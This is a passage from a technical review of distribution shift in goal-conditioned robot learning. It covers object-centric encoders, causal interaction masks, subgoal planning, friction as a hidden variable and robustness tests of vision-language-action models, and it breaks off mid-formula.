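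Chuck and colleagues compared their method's answers with the true contacts in simulated robot tasks. Half of the test cases were interactions, so random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. In a block-pushing task, the method was wrong in 5.1 per cent of cases, compared with 43.7 per cent for the attention-based approach that CoDA uses. In a simulated kitchen, the figures were 7.2 and 21.8 per cent. The method was less reliable in an abstract test with six variables, where its error was 25.1 per cent.

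They used the results to improve hindsight relabelling. If the arm never touches a block, ordinary relabelling treats the block's resting place as a goal the arm achieved. Keeping only trajectories in which the arm influenced the block made learning up to four times as efficient. Selecting trajectories by learned interactions worked as well as selecting them by true contacts, and sometimes better.

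This removes the need for a hand-written mask, but the method still received each object's state as a separate variable. The experiments measured how fast an agent learns and did not withhold combinations of objects, so they do not show that a learned mask would have solved the two-box task.

Other methods start from images. *Causal Process Models* (2025) trains agents to decide at each step which objects to connect, and predicts movements better than models that connect every object, particularly when the number of objects varies. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) reads the connections from a network's attention weights, but assumes that the vectors extracted from the image already correspond to the right variables. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides some objects during training so the model must predict them from the others, and notes that some competing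 methods still need object labels.

*WhatIf* (2026) lets the action determine both which objects interact and how strongly. This suits manipulation, where pushing in a slightly different direction can change whether two blocks collide.

### Planning one object at a time

A learned mask improves the model of the dynamics, but the policy still has to account for how objects depend on each other over many steps. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into shorter ones by choosing subgoals that change only a few objects.

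A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, proposes states that the recorded behaviour might reach within a fixed number of steps. The agent uses its value function to discard proposals that are too hard to reach and pick the remaining one closest to the final goal. The policy pursues that subgoal for a while, then the process repeats. Value estimates are more reliable over short distances, so the policy doesn't need an accurate value for the whole rearrangement.

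In scenes with three cubes, these subgoals moved an average of 1.36 cubes, although nothing explicitly required them to move so few. Subgoals from a network trained to produce a single weighted average of the possible subgoals moved 2.96 cubes. Averaging a subgoal that moves the red cube with one that moves the blue cube gives a subgoal that moves both part of the way.

Haramati and colleagues tested the method with supplied object states and with camera images. For images, a separate network learned to represent each scene as a set of object-like parts without any labels. With three cubes, success rose from 51.5 to 82.5 per cent for supplied states when they added subgoals, and from 25.0 to 64.3 per cent for images. They then tested the same agents, without further training, on scenes with more cubes:

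| Number of cubes | Supplied states (%) | Images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (as in training) | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| 4 | 65.3 | 38.3 |
| 5 | 49.0 | 19.3 |
| 6 | 25.7 | 9.5 |

The extra chances to fail with more cubes explain only part of the decline. If success with each cube were independent and as likely as in three-cube scenes, the agent would succeed with six cubes 68 per cent of the time (0.825²) from supplied states and 41 per cent from images. The actual rates were far lower, so the agent must have handled each cube less reliably. Longer sequences of moves and more crowded tables probably both contribute.

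So the method works without being given object variables or a mask, at least in simulation. But Haramati and colleagues acknowledge that its success with image inputs depends on a good estimate of the separate objects.

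## What do learned object representations solve, and where do they fail?

When a mug replaces the block in condition (d), the camera image is unlike any in the training data. A factored model cannot help until an encoder turns that image into a description of objects. The two methods that Yang and colleagues cite for new objects or scenes encode the whole image at once. Object-centric encoders instead produce a set of vectors, ideally one for each object.

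### Encoding a whole scene

In the earlier of the two methods, a robot practises on goals it generates itself. A standard image model might generate a goal with a red puck when only a blue one is on the table. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by separating what stays constant during an episode from what changes. The model encodes the first image as a context vector z_c and each later image as a vector z_t. Training penalises information in z_t but not in z_c, so colour, shape and lighting end up in z_c, while z_t mostly encodes the object's position. To generate a feasible goal, the robot keeps the current z_c and draws a new z_t.

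A real robot learned to push 20 objects, mostly from about three hours of random movements. The median distance from the goal was 14.0 cm for these objects and 11.5 cm for new ones, compared with 17.1 cm for a version with a standard image model. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the new objects may not have been easier, but they do not seem to have been harder. Errors of more than 10 cm are large for a pushing task.

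The other method, VIP, learns from videos of people. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, treat each stretch of video as an attempt to reach its last frame. They train an encoder φ so that the distance between φ(o) and φ(g) reflects how many steps separate frame o from final frame g. A robot that moves from image o to image o′ then earns a reward equal to the reduction in distance:

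r = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖.

With this reward, a standard planning method solved about 30 per cent of the test tasks, although the encoder had not been trained on robot data. A larger planning budget raised this to about 45 per cent. With other pretrained encoders, the larger budget made results worse because the planner found ways to earn reward without doing the task.

Each of these tasks has a single goal, which the policy does not receive as input. VIP therefore provides evidence that a measure of progress can carry over to new scenes, but it doesn't test whether one policy can reach goals missing from its training data.

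### Moving the shift from the policy to the encoder

Let z = φ(x) be the representation of image x. If a policy receives only z, a shift can affect it only by changing the distribution of z. The distance d₁ between training and test can't be larger for z than for x, because every set of representations corresponds to a set of images. But it can be much smaller. For example, if training images show only blocks, test images show only mugs in the same places, and the encoder gives both objects the same z, then d₁ is 2 for the images and 0 for the representations. Alignment across backgrounds, described earlier, relies on the same effect.

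The encoder still has to process the unfamiliar image, so the shift moves from the policy to the encoder. This is often an improvement because an encoder can learn from images without actions or rewards, which are much easier to collect than demonstrations. The encoder may have been trained on images of thousands of mugs even if the policy has only been trained to push blocks.

The encoder may give the mug an unfamiliar z, in which case the policy still faces covariate shift. Or it may give the mug a familiar z even though the mug needs a different push, perhaps because of its handle. The correct action for that z then differs between training and test, so the encoder has turned covariate shift into concept shift.

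An encoder helps much less with the left-hand goals in condition (a). Even an accurate encoder outputs a goal position 20 cm left of the midline, and the policy never received such a position in training. The encoder could remove this shift by outputting only the displacement between block and goal, but then the limits of translation symmetry discussed earlier apply. The encoder may also be less accurate on the left if its own training images never showed a block there.

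### How slot attention divides an image

Many object-centric encoders use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into feature vectors x₁, …, x_N, which describe different regions and include their positions. Slot attention then summarises these in K vectors, called slots:

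1. Draw K starting slots at random from a single learned normal distribution.
2. Compute a score for each region i and slot j, M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps with D outputs.
3. Divide each region among the slots. Slot j gets the share exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il), so the shares of a region add up to 1.
4. For each slot, average the features of all regions, weighted by the slot's shares.
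5. Update each slot with a small recurrent network that combines its old value with this average. Then return to step 2, for three rounds in total during training.

Step 3 makes the slots compete for each region. Suppose part of a red block has a score of 2 with the first slot and 0 with the second. The slots' shares of that part are then 0.88 and 0.12. The first slot's average moves towards the red block, which tends to raise the slot's scores with the rest of the block in the next round. Ordinary attention would instead make each slot's weights add up to 1 across regions, so both slots could put most of their weight on the red block and almost none on a blue one.

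The network can learn this without labels. A decoder turns each slot into an image and a mask, then combines the masked images into one. Training reduces the difference between the combined image and the original. All slots start from the same distribution and share parameters, so any slot can hold any object, and a designer can add slots at test time. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six simple objects. When given 11 slots, the model still separated the objects well in scenes of up to ten.

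They expected complicated backgrounds and textures to cause trouble. According to *FORLA* (2025), recent slot methods for real-world images all build on foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data. These methods reconstruct the foundation model's features instead of the pixels. The designer usually has to choose the number of slots in advance, which *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to make unnecessary.

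### Matching the goal image to the current one

A policy that receives its goal as an image must match objects between the current image and the goal image to determine where each one should go. Slots have no fixed order, so the red cube may be in the first slot of the current image and the third slot of the goal image. An object may also be hidden in one of the two images.

Two years before the subgoal method described in the previous section, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, handled this matching inside the policy. Their encoder represents an image as 24 particles instead of slots. Each particle has a position, a size and a few numbers that describe its appearance. For each particle xᵢ in the current image, the policy computes a weighted average over the particles yⱼ in the goal image:

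Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(yⱼ), with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(q(xᵢ) · k(yⱼ) / √d).

The maps q, k and v are learned, and d is the dimension of their outputs. If q and k come to depend on colour, the red cube in the current image places most of its attention weight on the red cube in the goal image and so receives its target position. Other attention layers compare objects within the current image, which lets the policy account for a cube that is in the way. A final layer combines the results into one action, whatever the order or number of particles.

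In simulation, an arm trained this way pushed three cubes to their goals in 91.9 per cent of attempts. A policy with a single-vector encoder could not learn the task with more than one cube. An ordinary network also did much worse than structured policies when all of them received the cubes' true coordinates, so part of the advantage comes from the policy's structure rather than the encoder.

An earlier method, SMORL, avoids much of the matching problem by pursuing one object's goal at a time. It did nearly as well as the new policy with three separate cubes. When the cubes had to end up next to each other, SMORL succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the new policy 96 per cent, when both were given true coordinates.

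Haramati and colleagues also tried slot attention as the encoder. It performed as well as the particles with one cube, but its success rate was about zero with two, because the encoder often put both cubes in a single slot. The policy then learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their goals, which was probably the best it could do with a single location for two objects.

### More cubes, new shapes and new colours

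Haramati and colleagues trained another policy on three cubes in varying colours and tested it on up to six. An attempt counted as a success only if every cube reached its goal, and the success rate fell from 84 per cent with three cubes to 72 with four, 57 with five and 40 with six. The share of individual cubes that reached their goals fell less, from 94 per cent with three to 83 with six.

The encoder's training images came from six-cube scenes, so the extra cubes were new only to the policy. Policies trained with only one or two cubes did much worse with just one more, probably because they had little or no practice with cubes getting in each other's way.

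Haramati and colleagues also prove a guarantee for additional objects. It assumes that the best value function is built from the same kind of attention as the policy's. Suppose that, with up to M objects, the learned values are within ε of the best ones and the attention weights are within δ. With k more objects, the error in the values is at most

3ε + (3(M + k) + 2) δ / (1 − γ).

For three training cubes, two extra cubes and the paper's discount factor γ of 0.98, the second term is 850δ. Under the theorem's assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 50, so the bound is useful only if the attention weights are accurate to within about 0.06. The bound also covers at most M − 1 extra objects, which is two here, so it doesn't apply to the test with six cubes.

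The same work includes a close relative of condition (d), in which the objects change but their number stays at three. Average success rates were:

| Change at test | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.9 |
| Stars instead of cubes | 90.2 |
| Cubes 1.5 times as long | 74.3 |
| Cubes twice as long | 40.3 |
| Cubes twice as long and twice as wide | 2.6 |
| Colours new to the policy only | 37.9 |
| Colours new to the policy and the encoder | 55.0 |
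| Cubes 20 times as heavy | 75.1 |

When Haramati and colleagues reconstructed images from the particles, the stars came out as cubes. This did little harm because a star of that size moves much like a cube. The stretched cubes came out as groups of several cubes, and the policy did worse the more their shape differed from a cube's. So an encoder can represent a new object as a familiar one even when the action that works on the familiar object is wrong for the new one. A mug probably moves more like the star than like the longest stretched cube, as long as the arm does not have to push its handle.

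Surprisingly, colours new to both the encoder and the policy hurt performance less than colours new only to the policy. The encoder mapped each unknown colour to the nearest known one, such as brown to green and orange to yellow. Haramati and colleagues suspect that the particular combination of colours mattered more than whether the encoder had been trained on them. If two cubes receive the same code, or one cube receives different codes in the current and goal images, the policy cannot match each cube to its goal position.

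Heavier cubes look the same but respond differently to a push, as in condition (e). The policy still performed fairly well, probably because it observes the result of each small push and can correct the next one. It could not make such corrections if it had to send a puck to a distant target with a single strike.

### Which encoders transfer?

A much larger experiment distinguishes colours that are new only to the policy from colours that are also new to the encoder. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 240 encoders on simulated images of a robotic finger and a cube in eight colours. Each encoder turned an image into a single vector of ten numbers, without slots. They then trained 11,520 policies to touch or push the cube, using only four of those colours.

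When the test colours were new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, policies that did well in training also tended to do well at test. In the touching task, policies whose encoders reconstructed their training images accurately also tended to do well. Neither training performance nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted success when the colours were new to the encoder too.

Träuble and colleagues tested the encoders directly. They trained a small network to read facts such as the cube's position from the representation, then measured its errors on images with a similar shift. In both cases, encoders that gave smaller errors tended to produce policies that transferred better. Learning to touch the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computing as training the small network, so the test is a way to choose an encoder with relatively little computing. But it needs some labelled images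 of the new conditions, and a designer who has not anticipated mugs will not have them.

Encoders that stored each fact in a separate number had no advantage once the researchers accounted for how accurately a network could read the facts, but adding noise to the images during encoder training helped with colours new to the encoder.

The policies were also robust to a new shape. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of the sphere on average. When the sphere's colour was new to the encoder, nearly 70 per cent of policies did. Träuble and colleagues then selected 50 policies whose encoders had done well in the direct test and ran them on a real robot with no further training. About 80 per cent of them brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube. The researchers also report successful pushes on the real robot but give no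 success rate.

These results are encouraging for condition (d), although reaching a sphere is easier than pushing one to a target. They are not evidence about condition (a), because the cube in the touching task could be anywhere in the arena during training, and the policy in the pushing task received the target's coordinates directly. Haramati and colleagues also placed cubes and goals at random on the table.

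### Finding objects in unfamiliar images

Slot-based encoders, unlike single-vector encoders, have to decide where one object ends and another begins, so a shift can cause errors at this additional step. Dittadi and colleagues studied object-centric models under occlusion and changes in colour and texture. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2024) went further by testing on entire datasets that the models had not been trained on.

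One study tested three slot-based models, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, on eight datasets with 25,323 images in total. The main score measured how closely each model's division of an image into objects matched reference masks. All three models transferred reasonably well, including to synthetic scenes.

Models trained on synthetic scenes, by contrast, did well on other synthetic scenes but poorly on photographs. Adding photographs stopped helping at around 16,000 images. A robotics team with a simulator may therefore gain more from a modest set of real photographs than from many more simulated images, although Didolkar and colleagues did not test robots.

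Didolkar and colleagues also compared the slot models with Segment Anything, a large model trained on human-supervised masks. Its strongest version separated objects best on seven of the eight datasets, but a smaller version restricted to a fixed number of masks did worse than the slot models on many of them. They gave the slot models some help by setting the number of slots to suit each dataset. The number of objects may not be known in advance in practice, such as when a robot enters an unfamiliar kitchen.

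Most earlier slot models for real images kept their pretrained encoder frozen. Didolkar and colleagues instead trained the encoder further on the task of finding objects, which improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Earlier attempts to do this had collapsed because the same encoder produced the features that the slots had to reconstruct, so training could make those features trivial to reconstruct. Didolkar and colleagues avoided this by using a second, frozen copy of the encoder to produce them.

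A good mask shows only that the encoder has found the object. The slot could still encode the mug's position or orientation badly, and a policy depends on that information. The direct test that Träuble and colleagues used would usefully complement the mask scores.

### Do slots still help?

The best evidence for slots would be a world model that plans better because it predicts objects separately. Two systems from 2026 test this. Both encode the image as slots with a frozen encoder, predict how the slots will change after each action, and search through possible action sequences.

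The first, ObjectZero, learned two simulated robot tasks, touching a target object and lifting a block. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) reports that it matched or beat other object-centric methods. But it did only about as well as EfficientZeroV2, the planner without slots that it is based on, so separating the objects brought no clear gain here.

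COMET, from a team with the same lead author, did better. It gives each slot a learned relevance score so the policy can focus on the objects that matter. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight tasks. Early in training, its average score was higher than those of UniZero, a similar planner without slots, and several object-centric methods. The clearest gains were in two visually simple tasks where the agent had to compare objects.

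COMET had no advantage in block lifting. Vakhitov and colleagues think this is because the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in the same slot. This resembles the failure with two cubes in Haramati and colleagues' experiment, and it happened without any unfamiliar objects.

One safeguard is to keep an ordinary encoder alongside the object finder. *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups the discovered objects into categories by appearance, trains the encoder to predict those categories, and processes each category with a separate network. If the object finder misses everything, the encoder can still learn from rewards. In Crafter, a survival game with many kinds of object, the method scored 12.3, compared with 4.2 and 3.9 for two earlier object-based methods. Yi and colleagues report that it also generalised to unseen combinations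 of objects where the other methods failed.

One argument against slots is that large pretrained encoders already transfer well without them. VIP's encoder was trained without robot data, and Segment Anything separates objects better than slot models when its number of masks is not limited. Slots also add computation. In both ObjectZero and COMET, the computation needed to relate objects grows with the square of the number of slots.

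However, slots and pretrained encoders can be combined. For block lifting, both ObjectZero and COMET used DINOSAUR, which applies slot attention to the features of a large pretrained encoder. Neither system's experiments show whether grouping these features into objects helps a policy more than using them directly, because none of their baselines uses a large pretrained encoder without slots.

The case for separate object representations is stronger when the number of objects varies or each object has its own goal, because the policy can apply what it learned about one cube to another. There is much less to gain when the scene has only one object, such as a mug on a table. Nair et al. and Träuble et al. used encoders without slots, and their policies still handled single objects they had never encountered.

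## How do the shifts combine in practical systems, and how can they be told apart?

A robot that moves to a new workplace may have to push an unfamiliar mug across a grey, sticky table. If it fails, the success rate alone does not show which change caused the failure, and the remedies are very different. For example, training the encoder on pictures of mugs will not help if the arm pushes too gently on the sticky surface. The following table applies the four accounts to the five conditions of the table task.

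| Condition and account | What changes | What stays fixed | What training must have covered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Left-hand goal: covariate shift | The positions of the goal and, later, the block | The right push for each state and goal | Left-hand pushes, or the same displacements on the right if both halves work alike | Collect left-hand pushes, or build in translation symmetry |
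| (b) Colour stops tracking the side: spurious feature | Which colours go with which goals | The positions and the right pushes | Each kind of goal on both colours | Remove the colour from the input, or swap colours in the data |
| (c) Two blocks to move: factored MDP | The combination of positions | How each block responds to the arm | Each block's movements, and collisions if the blocks touch | Generate the missing combinations, or plan one object at a time |
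| (d) Mug: representation | The image, and perhaps how the object slides | The right push, if the mug slides like a block | Images of varied objects, at least for the encoder | Train the encoder on more images |
| (e) Sticky surface: none of the four | How far a push moves the block | The starting states and goals | Several surfaces, with some sign of which is which | Add a friction reading or a memory of recent pushes |

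### A sticky surface changes the right action

Suppose the arm must send a puck to a target 50 cm away with a single strike. A puck that leaves the arm at speed v slides v²/(2 × 9.8 × μ) metres, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The right speed is 1.40 metres per second if μ is 0.2, and 1.98 if μ is 0.4. The puck and the target are in the same places in both cases, so the same state and goal require different actions. Condition (e) is therefore not covariate shift in (s, g).

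The friction f acts as a hidden cause. If an expert who knows the friction follows π_E(a | s, g, f), the correct action given only the state and goal has the distribution

P(a | s, g) = Σ_f P(f | s, g) π_E(a | s, g, f).

The expert's rule is the same on every table, but P(a | s, g) changes whenever the mix of surfaces does.

More varied training data alone do not solve this. A policy trained equally on both surfaces, but unable to tell them apart, might settle on the average speed of 1.69 m/s. The puck would then slide 73 cm on the smoother table and 36 cm on the rougher one. The policy could use a memory of the last push and how far the puck moved in place of a friction reading, but only if the arm gets more than one strike.

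### Four tests for a failing policy

To find out which account fits a particular failure, an engineer can first estimate how much the training and test inputs overlap. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish them, as described earlier. A cruder check is to copy the actions from the most similar training examples. If copying succeeds, the task needed little generalisation, and a policy that fails at the task has probably fitted its training data badly.

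The next test is the recolouring check described earlier, which shows whether an irrelevant feature changes the action. A policy that ignores its goal would pass this check, so it is just as important to test whether the action changes, as it should, when the goal changes and the scene stays the same.

Another test recombines factors that training covered separately. It measures the success rate with neither factor changed, with each changed alone, and with both changed. If the policy succeeds with each change alone but fails with both, the likely cause is that training lacked the combination.

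Finally, the engineer can replace the encoder's output with the true state, which usually means training a second policy on exact positions in a simulator. In Haramati and colleagues' subgoal experiments, success fell steeply with more cubes even when the policy received their true positions, so the encoder was only part of the problem.

None of these tests directly detects a change in friction. To detect one, the engineer can repeat a recorded push from the same starting position. If the block stops somewhere else, the dynamics have changed.

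### Three ways to classify the changes

Published taxonomies differ partly because they classify different things. Kirk and colleagues use the contextual MDP to sort changes by the part of the environment they alter. This groups a left-hand goal with a new pair of block targets because both alter the reward, even though the two changes need different training data.

OoD-Bench, a benchmark for image classifiers, categorizes shifts by how the distributions differ instead. Its two categories, diversity shift and correlation shift, roughly match the new values and broken correlations described earlier. Diversity shift covers both left-hand goals and red table tops, but deleting the unfamiliar feature helps only with the red table tops.

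A third approach classifies changes by the policy's inputs and outputs. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 kinds of change for robots that follow written instructions. A change is visual if it alters the initial images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would act differently. A change can have one or more of these labels, which gives seven possible combinations. A new surface colour is only visual, a new destination for a carrot is semantic and behavioural, and a new object is usually all three.

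In most behavioural changes, the expert acts differently because the image or instruction is different, so the labelling rule can stay the same, as covariate shift requires. The exception is a purely behavioural change, where the policy receives the same image and instruction but must act differently, as in condition (e). Gao and colleagues list two such changes, in hidden properties of objects and of the scene, and give friction as an example of both.

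Robotics researchers rarely test such changes. Gao and colleagues compare 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and robot-learning projects, only two of which varied a hidden property of an object. Neither of their own two sets of experiments varied one. Their taxonomy also considers one change at a time and leaves out problems specific to long tasks, so condition (c) does not fit naturally into it.

### New starts and new goals together

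The Push Left-Right test by Yang and colleagues is a small example of the recombination test, because it changes the starting side and the goal side separately and together. Three other groups of tasks in their benchmark have the same design. The results for GOAT, their algorithm, were as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Both familiar | New goal | New start | Both new | Both new, if losses were independent |
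|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Left-Right | 95.9 | 69.3 | 76.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 |
| Pick Left-Right | 97.3 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 88.3 | 85.5 |
| Slide Left-Right | 79.0 | 41.3 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 30.8 |
| Push Near-Far | 92.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |

The last column assumes that each change removes a fixed share of the successes. In Push Left-Right, a new goal leaves 69.3/95.9 of them and a new start leaves 76.0/95.9. Multiplying 95.9 per cent by both fractions gives 54.9 per cent, about six points below the actual result.

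In all three left-right tasks, GOAT did better than this prediction when both the start and the goal were new. The likely reason is that a block pushed from one left-hand position to another has to move as far, and in the same directions, as in training. A push from right to left usually covers a longer distance and always goes left. When sliding a puck, GOAT did better with a new start and a new goal than with a new goal alone.

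The near-far task fits this explanation. Training used positions within 15 cm of the centre, and test positions could be further out. Two distant positions can be on opposite sides of the table, so changing both may require a longer push than any in training. On this task, the advantage disappeared, and success was slightly below the prediction.

The evidence from Push Left-Right alone is weak, because results for the new combinations varied by about seven points between training runs, roughly as much as the gap between prediction and outcome. The 19-point gap in sliding is stronger evidence. If the explanation is right, the number of unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to difficulty, since a second change can cancel part of the first one's effect.

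### One explanation for several changes

In *DSAP*, Wang and colleagues attribute failures on new goals to confounding. They assume that a hidden variable z, such as the shape of the object an arm has to lift, influences both the state s and the goal g. Replacing a cube with a sphere, for example, changes both. In a causal diagram, z creates a backdoor path, s ← z → g → a, along which the state and the action can correlate even if neither directly affects the other.

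The textbook correction averages over the goals:

P(a | do(s)) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) P(g).

The designer does not know the distribution of test goals, so Wang and colleagues use a learned causal graph in its place. The graph records which variables, including the action, influence which variables at the next step, like the parent sets of a factored MDP. DSAP learns the graph by predicting each next state, with a penalty that favours few connections. An encoder then uses the graph to filter out variables that have no causal link to the action or the rest of the state, such as a block the arm cannot move. The policy receives the filtered state, the graph and the goal.

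Wang and colleagues tested DSAP on three simulated tasks with changed conditions. In Lift, a sphere replaced the cube. In Wipe, the table had more friction. Stack added an immovable black block and also changed the shape and colour of the two blocks to be stacked. Success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP | 94.6 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| GRADER (also learns a causal graph) | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.9 |
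| ICIN (assumes the true graph is known) | 90.1 | 78.4 | 61.5 |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4 | 75.6 | 81.3 |
| DSAP without the filtering | 69.6 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| SAC (a standard algorithm) | 23.8 | 21.5 | 25.7 |

The results clearly show that DSAP works, but they are weaker evidence that confounding caused the failures. A goal-conditioned policy always receives g, and holding g fixed already blocks the path s ← z → g → a. The formula above averages over goals, so it describes what an agent would do in a state if its goal were drawn at random, but the arm has to act on one particular goal.

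Higher friction fits the diagram even less well. It makes the table respond differently to the arm, whereas the diagram shows a common cause of the state and the goal. It probably also keeps most of the graph's connections and changes only their strength. The arm may have succeeded at wiping because it could observe its progress and correct its movements.

Stack adds a black block and introduces new shapes and colours at the same time, so its result cannot be attributed to any one change. The black block is a distraction that the filter can remove, and the new colours may be irrelevant, but the new shapes can change how the arm should grip. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes would separate their effects. DSAP's lead over GRADER on this task is also only three points, well within the variation between runs, and even a wrong graph gave 81.3 per cent.

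The ablation supports the narrower claim that filtering the state through a graph raised success by 25 to 32 points. This result is consistent with the spurious-feature and factored-MDP accounts, and it can be explained without the hidden variable.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

General-purpose robot models face many of these changes at once. Most of these models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, so researchers call them vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The instruction serves as the goal g. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, reports that scores are now close to the maximum, with four recent models between 97 and 99 per cent.

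These scores require little generalisation, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*). In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) applied the copying check described above. Their program finds similar moments in the demonstrations and reuses the recorded actions, with no policy training, and it succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time. They also found that the actions of nine public VLAs stayed close to the demonstrations.

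*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the instruction and the success condition to another object in the same scene, and success fell nearly to zero. A model told to put butter in the basket picked up the alphabet soup instead, as in the scene's original task. With the instruction left blank, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks, but significantly worse on long tasks.

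The models probably learned to recognise the task from the scene. If each scene nearly always comes with the same instruction, the instruction adds almost no information, and training does little to make the model use it. This differs from condition (b), where the policy relies on an irrelevant colour that happens to predict the goal, because here the scene predicts the goal so well that the instruction is redundant.

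Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour when they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene. The arm still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood. Models could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. This failure resembles condition (c), but the combined task also has a new instruction and takes longer, so the missing combination may not be the only cause.

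When the objects were moved further, OpenVLA and π₀, two widely used models, never succeeded in one group of tasks, while the newer π₀.₅ succeeded 38 per cent of the time. In another test, OpenVLA and π₀ stopped succeeding once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and π₀.₅ still had some success up to about 0.4. Fei and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.4 per cent for π₀ in their layout test, but that test includes scenes where the only change is extra objects.

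### One change at a time

LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors separately. Success rates for two of the ten models, in per cent, were:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |

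The goal-swapping test suggests that the models were often not using the instruction, so stable results after a change of wording are not enough to show a good grasp of language. A test that changes something irrelevant therefore needs to be paired with one that changes something relevant.

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories, which they made by replaying the original actions in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, camera angles, wordings, image noise and extra objects. Success under new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

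That difference follows from how they made the data. A recorded action can be reused when a change, such as a new camera angle, does not affect which action is correct. An arm that starts in a different pose has to move differently, so a recorded trajectory cannot provide the correct actions. The additional data contained no new starting poses or moved target objects, and Fei and colleagues left out changes in object pose because automatically generated trajectories were unreliable.

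Newer models have largely solved the problem with starting poses. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 96.2 per cent on that part of the benchmark, compared with 31.9 for OpenVLA-OFT. Its overall score was 87.8 per cent, compared with 69.6 for OpenVLA-OFT, and it scored 91.2 per cent on reworded instructions. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult.

A high score on LIBERO-Plus does not necessarily mean that a model can produce new behaviour. Grachev and colleagues' copying program lost less performance under these changes than any policy they tested. Many of the changed scenes therefore seem to require actions already in the demonstrations, and the main difficulty is recognising which ones apply.

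### Two changes at a time

Fei and colleagues also combined the changes in pairs, leaving out the reworded instructions. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each of the 15 pairs. To measure how the changes interact, they calculated the covariance between the two changes among successful attempts. This covariance is negative exactly when the success rate with both changes is lower than the independence rule used above for GOAT predicts. Four of the pairs, with success rates in per cent and 97.1 as the unperturbed rate, were:

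| Pair | First change alone | Second change alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Background and lighting | 85.8 | 82.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

All 15 pairs did worse than independence predicts. The interaction was statistically significant for 12 of them, and the three exceptions all involved lighting.

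This is the opposite of the result for left-right pushes. A left-hand start makes the displacement to a left-hand goal familiar again, but a new background doesn't make a new camera angle more familiar. Both changes probably make the objects harder to locate, and a model that can compensate for one loss of information may not be able to compensate for two. The small drop for a new background alone therefore understates the effect a new background can have, since the same change lowered performance by about 20 points when the camera had also moved.

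Zhou and colleagues' benchmark allows changes to objects, positions, wording and surroundings to be combined with each other, but not with changes to the task itself, because some of the resulting tasks would be impossible. This keeps the tests valid, but it also means they never combine a new goal with a new scene.

### Correlations between separate datasets

Large robot datasets often consist of smaller ones, and combining them can create spurious correlations even if each part is carefully balanced. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. They told three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently picked up a Coke instead, which is a task that occurs only in another part.

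Xing and colleagues measure the problem with normalised mutual information. Let u be a factor that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and v one that does not, such as the camera viewpoint. Their measure is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

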